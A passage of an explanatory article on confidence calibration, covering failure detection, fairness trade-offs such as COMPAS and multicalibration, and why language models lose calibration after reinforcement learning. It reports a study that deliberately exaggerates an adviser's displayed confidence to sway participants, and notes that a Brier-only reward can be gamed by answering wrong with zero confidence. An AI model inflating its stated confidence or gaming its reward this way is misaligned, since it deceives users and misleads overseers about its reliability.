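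Calibration could have little effect on this comparison. The comparison sets the abstention rate directly, so errors in the confidences do not affect the result if they preserve the order. The models also differed much less in ECE than in accuracy. The result is good evidence about which of those models to choose, but it does not show what happens when a program compares the stated confidence with a fixed threshold.

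### Catching the classifier's mistakes

Failure detection, or failure prediction, is the task of telling wrong predictions from right ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% for a constant score. Another measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the average risk over all coverages.

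Zhu and colleagues used both to test training methods that improve calibration. The table gives their results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. They do not report the ECE for label smoothing.

| Training | ECE | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 90.8% | 0.99% |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 86.9% | 1.51% |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 90.7% | 1.07% |
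| Label smoothing | – | 81.9% | 2.45% |

Focal loss cut the ECE by more than half and left the confidence ranking about as good as before. Mixup also improved calibration, but using its confidence to filter out mistakes would have let more errors through on average. Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods bring average confidence closer to accuracy partly by lowering the confidence of correct predictions, whose scores then overlap more with those of wrong predictions. An 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

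The harm is not universal. On CIFAR-100, mixup gave a lower AURC than ordinary training in three of the four networks tested, though in two of those three the ranking was still slightly worse and the gain came from better accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also propose a training method that searches for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely raise the loss. The method improved both calibration and failure detection in their tests, so the two aims need not conflict. In a 2024 follow-up, they report that many popular methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also hinder failure detection on familiar ones.

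Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object to judging a method only by how well its confidence scores rank correct predictions above wrong ones. A method that changes the training can make the classifier fail on easy cases, and if those failures are easy to spot, its AUROC goes up. They prefer the AURC because it also counts errors that a better classifier would have avoided. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability of the true class, ranked predictions better than averaging over many runs with dropout did. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was lower (better), at 6.7% against ConfidNet's 7.3%.

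Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields that had seldom been tested against each other. Their data included wildlife photographs, tissue slides, corrupted images and classes absent from training. No method from the literature beat the ordinary softmax confidence across the whole range of data. ConfidNet cut the AURC from 1.0% to 0.5% on familiar tissue slides but raised it from 6.2% to 14.3% on familiar wildlife photographs. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best mainly on images very unlike the training classes.

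The raw softmax confidence is hard to beat for ranking predictions, even though it is often far too high. Very high confidences can round to exactly 1, which erases their order. Temperature scaling reduces this rounding, so it can still help with the ranking. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit ones. They recommend using 64 bits or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax.

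### People who use the score

When a person makes the final decision, how useful a confidence score is also depends on how that person reacts to it. Psychologists found that in some settings people rely more on confident advice, even when it is poorly calibrated. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) later tested whether exaggerating an adviser's confidence could improve decisions, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*.

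Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants 32 two-choice questions in one of four tasks: dating a painting, recognizing a city from a photograph, detecting sarcasm in online comments, or guessing a person's income level from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then revise their answer. The researchers presented the advice as coming from an AI, but it was the average answer of earlier participants. The advice had an ECE of 0.074, which the researchers considered roughly calibrated.

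In a first round, people adjusted their response after only about half of the questions. Their accuracy rose from between 64% and 73% to between 74% and 77%, depending on the task, but they would have done better by simply adopting the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small model to predict these reactions and used it to choose a new confidence for the advice:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

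Here the log-odds are those of the recommended answer, so the recommendation never changes. A positive β sets a minimum displayed confidence, which is 0.73 when β = 1. The fitted curve had a large β and made the advice look more certain than it was.

New participants, 50 per task, then received either the original or the exaggerated advice at random. The exaggerated advice led to more revisions and higher final accuracy in nearly all tasks. In a repeat of two of the tasks with British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with the exaggerated advice for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in the pooled American and British data.

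A simplified model from the same paper shows why this can happen. Suppose a person states a confidence of 0.75 in an answer that is right only 56% of the time, and follows advice only if the adviser's confidence is at least 0.1 higher than their own. If the adviser recommends the other answer with a calibrated confidence of 0.80, the person doesn't switch. If the adviser displays 0.86 instead, the exaggeration compensates for the person's overconfidence, and they switch to an answer that is right 80% of the time.

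This method works only when the advice is better than the person's judgement. In the experiments, the advice was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, well above the participants' own accuracy, and the method helped more on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. The fitted model of people's reactions predicts that they revise their answers most often when the advice is confident and wrong. A doctor who is better than the system at certain diagnoses could therefore be led to change correct ones.

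Vodrahalli and colleagues tested no experts, gave participants no feedback on individual questions and did not study how people adapt over time. Someone who learned from experience that "95%" meant 80% might start to discount the number. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and is not suitable for practical use. Still, the experiment shows that accurate probabilities do not guarantee that the people who read them will make the best decisions.

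### Thresholds set from known costs

Jaeger and colleagues argue that filtering requires a good ranking but not calibration. An engineer who wants to pass on 20% of cases, or to keep the error rate among the answered cases below 5%, can choose the threshold on a labelled validation set. They tried this on CIFAR-100 with a maximum error rate of 15%. The limit held almost exactly on familiar test images but began to fail on corrupted ones. Choosing a threshold this way, like fitting a temperature, depends on the validation data resembling the data in use.

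The argument for calibration is strongest when a user knows the costs of the possible outcomes and wants to act on the number itself. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 10 and a review by a doctor, who is always right, costs 1. If the probability of a correct answer is p, answering costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. The classifier should therefore answer only when p is above 0.9. In general,

threshold = 1 − (cost of review / cost of error)

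In the 100-prediction example, a classifier with this threshold answers the 60 cases where its confidence is 0.95 and makes 12 mistakes, while the doctor reviews the other 40. The mistakes cost 120 and the reviews cost 40, for a total of 160. After recalibration, the confidence in those 60 cases is 0.80, so the doctor reviews all 100 cases and the total cost is 100. Recalibration lowers the cost by more than a third without changing the ranking.

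Recalibration changes a decision only when it moves a score across the threshold, so its benefit depends on the costs that set the threshold. If an error cost only 4, the threshold would be 0.75, and the classifier would answer the same 60 cases with or without recalibration. The total cost would be 88 either way.

An engineer could also have found the lower-cost policy by testing thresholds on labelled data, as Jaeger and colleagues suggest, but would have to repeat the search whenever the costs changed. A calibrated probability can be used with any costs, including ones that a hospital sets later or a doctor varies by patient. If a decision rule uses only a calibrated two-class probability, the average cost calculated from the probabilities equals the actual average cost. Always choosing the action with the lowest calculated cost is therefore the best rule for anyone who sees only that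 probability.

In 2021 Zhao and colleagues defined decision calibration as a requirement of this kind. A classifier is decision-calibrated for a given set of users if the losses they expect from its probabilities match the losses they incur on average when they act on those probabilities. With many classes this is easier to achieve than full calibration, because the probabilities need to be reliable only for the decisions those users might make.

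The argument assumes that users take the confidence at face value, which a program does but the participants in the advice experiment did not. Calibration also leaves the grouping loss in place. Suppose that for the day-and-night network a review costs 1 and an error costs 8, so the network should answer when its confidence is above 0.875. Its confidence is always 0.90, so it answers every time, at an average cost of 0.80 per photograph. Sending all the night-time photographs to a person would reduce the average to 0.58, but that rule requires knowing the time of day, which can't be inferred from the confidence.

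## Calibration within groups of people

Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant a 0.7 probability of repaying a loan. The applicants come from two equally large groups, and 90% of the first group and 50% of the second would repay. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, because 70% of all applicants would repay, but its probability is 0.2 too low for the first group and 0.2 too high for the second. If the lender approves only applicants with a probability of at least 0.8, it refuses everyone, even though the first group's repayment rate is above that threshold.

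This is grouping loss in which the groups are kinds of people. A lender that knows each applicant's group and has enough labelled cases can recalibrate each group separately, which changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.5. This correction can conflict with other ideas of fairness, and it becomes much harder with thousands of overlapping groups.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Calibration by group became a public issue in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS. This tool, sold by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

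Critics of the analysis used other measures. Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS was calibrated by race, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Northpointe pointed to predictive parity, which means that the same share of each group's high-risk defendants reoffended.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides' figures could be correct. She used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. Once a threshold divides defendants into high and low risk, the error rates in each group obey

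false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the group's reoffending rate, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of its members rated high risk who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.

If PPV is 60% and the false negative rate is 35% in both groups, the reoffending rates from Broward County imply a false positive rate of 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. At any threshold, at least one of the two error rates must differ between the groups if predictive parity holds.

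### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without a threshold. Call the people for whom the event occurs positives and the others negatives. The theorem concerns three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share v of the people with score v are positives.
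- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.

The lender's original score of 0.7 for everyone satisfies both balance conditions but is not calibrated within groups. Correcting the scores to 0.9 and 0.5 calibrates them within each group but violates both balance conditions. For example, applicants who would repay now have an average score of 0.9 in one group and 0.5 in the other.

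Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate (share of positives). The result covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. If the three conditions hold approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short geometric proof. (Pleiss and his co-author Weinberger also worked on the 2017 paper about temperature scaling.) Let h be a person's score and μ the group's base rate. If the scores are calibrated within the group, then

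μ × (average of 1 − h among positives) = average of h(1 − h) = (1 − μ) × (average of h among negatives)

because a share h of the people with score h are positives. The average of 1 − h among positives is therefore (1 − μ)/μ times the average of h among negatives. The balance conditions require both averages to be the same in the two groups, but this ratio differs when the base rates differ. The only solution is for both averages to be zero, which means perfect prediction.

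Calibration within groups matters because a judge or lender has an incentive to take group membership into account if a score of 0.7 means different things in different groups. Balance matters because, without it, negatives in one group get higher risk scores than negatives in another, although, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) argues that a lack of balance is not necessarily discrimination. In its example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor might complain that the forecasts drove tourists away, since its dry days had a forecast of 80% and the other city's had 20%. But nobody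 could have told in advance which days would be dry.

### Calibration with one equal error rate

Pleiss and colleagues found that calibration is often compatible with equalizing one kind of error across groups, such as the average score among negatives, but only if the scores become less informative for the group with the lower error. Their method picks some members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, which preserves calibration.

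Suppose negatives have an average score of 0.3 in one group and 0.2 in another, whose base rate is 0.4. Replacing the scores of a random half of the second group with 0.4 raises its average among negatives to 0.3. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated way of equalizing these averages makes fewer errors, provided the first group's scores cannot be improved. They also prove that calibrated scores cannot equalize a second error measure as well unless prediction is perfect.

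They tried the method on three datasets:

- Income: equalizing false negatives between women and men widened the gap in false positives.
- Heart disease, with 906 patients: the aim was to equalize a weighted sum of both kinds of error between middle-aged adults and seniors. The groups were already almost equal on this measure, so the method changed little.
- COMPAS: no solution existed. Matching the false positive measure for black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving everyone the base rate.

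Pleiss and colleagues suggest that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better than compromising between them. For COMPAS, they think the most meaningful improvement would come from more data or better features for predicting the outcomes of black defendants.

### Multicalibration

A score that is calibrated within a few large groups can still be wrong for individuals in each group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repayment. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the score is calibrated for the community, but members who would certainly repay cannot get a loan.

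Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a large collection C. The groups may overlap, and C might contain, for example, every group defined by the values of four attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes to choose from, there are 77,520 such groups.

The definition allows a small tolerance α. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group if, after leaving out at most a fraction α of the members, for every score v, the average true probability among the remaining members with that score is within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every group in C.

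Recalibrating each group separately no longer works, because each person belongs to many groups and would get a different correction from each. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead correct a single set of predictions step by step:

1. Start with a probability of 0.5 for everyone, or with an existing model's predictions.
2. Divide the predictions into levels of width λ. Find a group and a level where the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance, ignoring combinations with too few people.
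3. Add the difference to the prediction of everyone in that combination, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such gap remains. Then give everyone in a level the level's average prediction.

In the lender's example, the search finds a gap at 0.7 of +0.2 for the first group and −0.2 for the second, and removes both with two corrections. When groups overlap, correcting one can create a gap in another, so the search has to recheck earlier groups. Engineers save the corrections and apply them in the same order to predictions for new people, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

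### Why the search ends and what it costs

Every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. Suppose n people at one level of a group have true probabilities that exceed their predictions by δ on average. Adding δ to their predictions changes their total squared error by

−2δ × nδ + nδ² = −nδ²

If everyone's prediction starts at 0.5, the total squared error for N people is at most N/4 at the start, and it cannot fall below zero. Let every group in C contain at least a share γ of the population. The search covers only combinations of at least αλγN people with a gap above α, so each correction lowers the total by more than α³λγN, and there can be at most 1/(4α³λγ) corrections. If α, λ and γ are all 0.1, the limit is 25,000. This calculation assumes exact frequencies, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for frequencies estimated with a small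 error.

Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, because each correction to the predictor lowers its squared error. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), this holds for any proper loss, but each correction also makes the predictor more complex.

The number of labelled examples needed is at most proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

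Adding groups raises the bound only slightly because their number enters through a logarithm, but halving α multiplies the bound by about 45. With α and γ both at 0.1, the bound is ten million times the logarithm, before constant factors. Part of the difficulty is that each correction changes who shares a level, so the data also determine which combinations the search checks next. Repeated checks on one sample could therefore fit its chance variation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record affects an answer much.

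An algorithm that checks groups one by one has a running time proportional to the number of groups. A learning algorithm that finds a group with wrong predictions without checking every group would be faster. However, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance whenever the collection contains a good rule. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time must therefore grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

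### Multicalibration compared with simpler methods

Medical risk scores are one reason to check calibration by group. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that calibration error differed by race in scores used to select patients for extra care. If a threshold on such a score decides who gets care, patients with the same needs may have unequal access. Before the 2024 paper, tests of multicalibration in practice had used small models or only one or two datasets.

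Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on data about income, lending, medical spending, tissue slides, faces and online comments. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset, such as seniors or black women, and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. They compared ordinary training alone with ordinary training followed by either multicalibration or a simple recalibration such as Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

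Multicalibration needs labelled data that the original model was not trained on. When Hansen and colleagues evaluated a model without multicalibration, they therefore added this data to its training set. This makes the comparison more realistic than training both models on the same reduced set.

On the tabular datasets, multicalibration did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks. It could help models that were badly calibrated to begin with, and it worked best on large image and language datasets. It was very sensitive to its settings and could overfit unless the researchers tried many of them. Platt scaling or isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well, with a small fraction of the computation and no settings to tune.

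The earlier argument that training should already have found any simple correction also applies to corrections for a single group. Its proofs assume an idealized training procedure, so experiments are needed to determine when it holds. Hansen and colleagues' largest models had 90 million parameters, so the results may not extend to much larger ones.

### Deployment at Meta

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses in hundreds of models, which together produce over a million predictions per second. According to the paper, earlier methods saw limited use in industry because engineers had to list the groups, the algorithms did not scale, and the corrections could make a model worse.

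MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains boosted decision trees to correct the model's predictions, and includes the current prediction among the trees' inputs. A tree can then select both a group and a score level, as in the original algorithm, such as people under 25 in Brazil with predictions between 0.6 and 0.7. Because a correction changes the predictions, MCGrad repeats the process for several rounds, training new trees on the corrected predictions each time.

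After each round, MCGrad multiplies all the logits by one fitted number, which is the same operation as temperature scaling. It stops before the first round that would raise the loss on held-out data. If that is round one, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged.

In live tests on 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, it improved NLL for 88.7% and ECE for 86.0%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure performance over all users. They show that corrections by group can improve a model as a whole, but they don't measure how well calibrated the deployed models became for particular groups. Tax and colleagues do, however, report better multicalibration on public benchmark data.

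The success at Meta is compatible with Hansen and colleagues' mixed results, since they too found that multicalibration works best with a lot of data. MCGrad's early stopping also addresses the overfitting they observed.

### Groups that the data do not identify

Multicalibration can protect only groups that the recorded features can identify. If a lender knows nothing about its applicants except which community they belong to, no algorithm can distinguish those who would repay from those who would not. MCGrad does not require a list of groups, but it still requires informative features.

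No imperfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group. Hansen and colleagues point out that a model is miscalibrated on the group of people whose outcomes it predicts wrongly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that a fair standard should include only groups that someone could have identified from the data beforehand. An auditor who selects successful borrowers after seeing the outcomes may only be selecting people who were lucky.

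### Small groups

A group that makes up 1% of a 10,000-person calibration set has 100 members. If they are spread evenly over ten score levels, each level has ten people, and an observed frequency near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.16. A correction based on so few people could easily make predictions for them worse. The algorithm therefore skips combinations of group and score level with too few people, so its guarantee does not cover very small groups.

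Small samples also inflate measured calibration error, so the group with the worst measured error tends to be the one with the most noise. Tax and colleagues divide each group's error by the variation expected from chance. If all predictions are 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is two standard deviations in a group of 100 and twenty in a group of 10,000. Their measure takes the largest gap over any range of scores, and it averages about 1.6 standard deviations even for a calibrated predictor, so the gap in the smaller group is weak evidence of miscalibration. The gap could still be real and harm the people in that group, but only more data can show whether it is real.

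The number of records can also overstate how much is known about a group. DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, note that large online services often collect many records from the same user, while standard calibration tests treat every record as independent. They developed a test that accounts for multiple records per user and found that its conclusions could differ considerably from those of standard tests.

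### Unfair decisions from calibrated scores

Multicalibration does not correct bias in the recorded outcomes. For example, risk tools often predict future arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a score perfectly calibrated for arrests will overstate that group's offending. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their method addresses only discrimination introduced while learning from the data, and that past injustice may justify preferential treatment even when the predictions are accurate.

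Unequal error rates can cause harm even when the outcomes are recorded correctly. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the groups equals the extra sentence multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the rates of 45% and 28% above and an extra sentence of 12 months, black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two months more on average than white defendants who would not. If a high score led to support instead of punishment, the same difference in rates would benefit black defendants more.

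Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that people need accurate probabilities in some uses. Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that lowered their predicted risk to equalize error rates would mislead them. Multicalibration would require the company to predict accurately within both populations, so it could not base the prediction on ancestry alone.

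When equal error rates matter, an institution can impose them on its decisions without changing the scores. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient way to turn multicalibrated scores into decisions that satisfy fairness constraints for overlapping groups. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the scores remain calibrated. But when base rates differ, equalizing both error rates generally requires treating some people with the same score differently because of their group.

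## Calibration of language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so the model is a classifier with a very large number of classes, and the usual definition of calibration applies. But someone who asks a question wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, and the probability of the next token often doesn't measure that.

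### Confidence in a token, in a meaning and in words

Next-token calibration means that tokens given a probability of 0.8 are the next token 80% of the time. This is enough to calibrate answers to multiple-choice questions, because the whole answer is a single letter.

The probability of a longer text is not enough to measure a model's confidence in its answer. That probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so it depends on the wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.2 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.1. The model will answer "Paris" in some form 80% of the time, but no single reply has a probability above 0.5. Averaging over the length of the text does not solve the problem. Erol (2026) used an average token probability as the confidence of a small model that describes photographs, in *Edge Reliability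 Gap in Vision-Language Models*. By a lenient test, 92% of the model's captions were correct, but its ECE was 0.43 because the confidences were far too low. Erol attributes this partly to the improbable tokens that accumulate in long captions.

Semantic calibration concerns the meaning of the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure it in three steps:

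1. Sample 50 answers to the same question.
2. Reduce each answer to a short standard form, if necessary with a second language model, and group the answers that mean the same.
3. Take the most common meaning as the prediction and its share of the samples as the confidence.

A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where that answer appears in 70% of runs. The method needs 50 runs per question, which makes it expensive to use outside research.

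The third kind of confidence is verbal, as when the model writes that it is 80% sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users and automated agents see only the generated text, so they depend on stated confidence and on signs such as hedging. Many commercial services also withhold token probabilities. A model can be well calibrated for one kind of confidence and badly calibrated for another.

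### Early results

In an influential early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the token probabilities of base models, which have only been pretrained on large amounts of text, were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and better calibrated in larger models. They also showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence.

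OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards preferred outputs, in this case based partly on human feedback. Before this stage, GPT-4's probabilities for the four options of multiple-choice questions lay close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Afterwards they were clearly less well calibrated. The same year, Tian and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities.

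Developers have replaced all these models several times since. The contrast between pretraining and later training has, however, reappeared in newer open models.

### Why pretraining tends to calibrate

Pretraining minimizes NLL on text, and a miscalibrated model leaves an easy reduction in NLL unused. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short version of the argument. Let A be the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let m be the total probability that the model gives to A, and let r be the share of real text that falls in A. Now multiply the probability of every text in A by s and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The loss changes by

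log[1 + (s − 1)m] − r log s

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is m − r. The loss can therefore be lowered by slightly decreasing s if the model gives A too much probability, or slightly increasing it if the model gives A too little. If the network is flexible enough for such a simple adjustment, training should already have made it, so m should be close to r. This condition is weaker than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold.

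Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to meanings, using a result by Błasiok and colleagues that a model is calibrated exactly when no remapping of its confidences lowers the expected loss. If a model's most common answer has a 70% share but is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer would reduce the loss. But a language model has to make this change token by token, starting with the first word, which it can do only if it can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be semantically calibrated when its own answers are easy for it to predict. They prove the equivalence between calibration and loss but only partly prove the other steps.

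Their experiments support the prediction. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including some with less than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when asked for a direct answer, whether in one word or a full sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. In a further test on school mathematics, they trained a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question. The models whose answers were easier to predict had lower calibration error.

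Image classifiers of the same architecture can be well or badly calibrated, while these base models were consistently well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often continue after the loss starts to rise, as in the 2017 training curves. This explanation applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text, so it gives no reason to expect calibration on, for example, questions chosen because many people believe the wrong answer.

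A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. A model with no information about a person's birthday is calibrated if it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, but whichever date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts with no pattern to learn, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

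### Why later training undoes it

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an answer for being correct or for pleasing a rater, and such a reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. The model minimizes NLL by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but it maximizes a reward for correct answers by always giving the first one. It then assigns that answer a probability of 1, although the answer is right only 60% of the time.

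Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version was well calibrated. A version fine-tuned on example conversations, using the same loss as pretraining, was also well calibrated, but to a lesser degree. A third version, which had also been through direct preference optimization, was significantly miscalibrated. This method trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and does not use a proper loss. Across their experiments, models with this kind of additional training were typically, but not always, overconfident.

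Written reasoning can break calibration even without later training. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the steps, so the condition for semantic calibration fails. Base models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on mathematics, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples.

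Kalai and colleagues add an explanation based on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of success therefore scores 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then scores on average

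p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so guessing pays only above 90% confidence.

This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain miscalibration. A model could guess every time and still report an accurate 10% confidence in its guess. Ordinary grading doesn't reward accurate confidence, because the reported number doesn't affect the grade.

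### The fitted temperature and the sampling temperature

Developers can fit a temperature to an overconfident tuned model, as they would to an overconfident image classifier, using questions with known answers. This requires access to the model's probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro report that two groups, Shen and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, applied temperature scaling to language models in 2024. When a model instead writes its confidence as a number in its answer, developers can correct that number with a fitted curve such as Platt scaling.

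Most people who use language models know temperature as a setting that controls how varied the generated text is. It uses the same formula as temperature scaling, but the user chooses the value by taste, without labelled data, and the program applies it to every token. Sampling temperature can therefore spoil calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the first answer appears in 78% of samples, although it is still right only 60% of the time. Near zero, it appears almost every time. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this by sampling at a temperature of 1, because their theory concerns the probabilities that the model learned.

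Raising the sampling temperature doesn't always make text more varied, as Mattei and Loureiro point out. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Ten continuations are equally likely after A, and only one is possible after B. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of B to 0.25. The first token becomes less certain, but more texts start with B and so have only one possible continuation, and the entropy of the whole text falls from 2.40 to 2.29. For a single classification, by contrast, a higher temperature always raises the entropy unless the classes are already equally likely.

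### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another remedy is to change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q, and trained it with

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

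With the Brier term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. If the correctness term were combined with NLL instead of the Brier term, this strategy would still score higher than an honest attempt in some cases, because NLL has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

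Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small base model from 2024, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares the results on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
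|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics it lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and the second model also reached 0.10. The gain carried over only partly to other subjects, where ECE was still large at 0.21. Part of the improvement came from having the model write about its uncertainty before stating a number. Without that step, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, but adding the step to the model trained only for correctness barely improved its ECE (0.34).

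Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but the table shows this only on datasets other than HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, the base model's stated confidence was even worse calibrated than the trained model's. Base models are often well calibrated when the confidence comes from repeated sampling, but pretraining does not specifically train a model to state its confidence accurately as a percentage.

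The main comparison also omits the simplest baseline, temperature scaling. On HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model's own token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the new method's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69). The probabilities were far too high (ECE 0.36), but rescaling might have corrected much of that.

### Measurements from 2026

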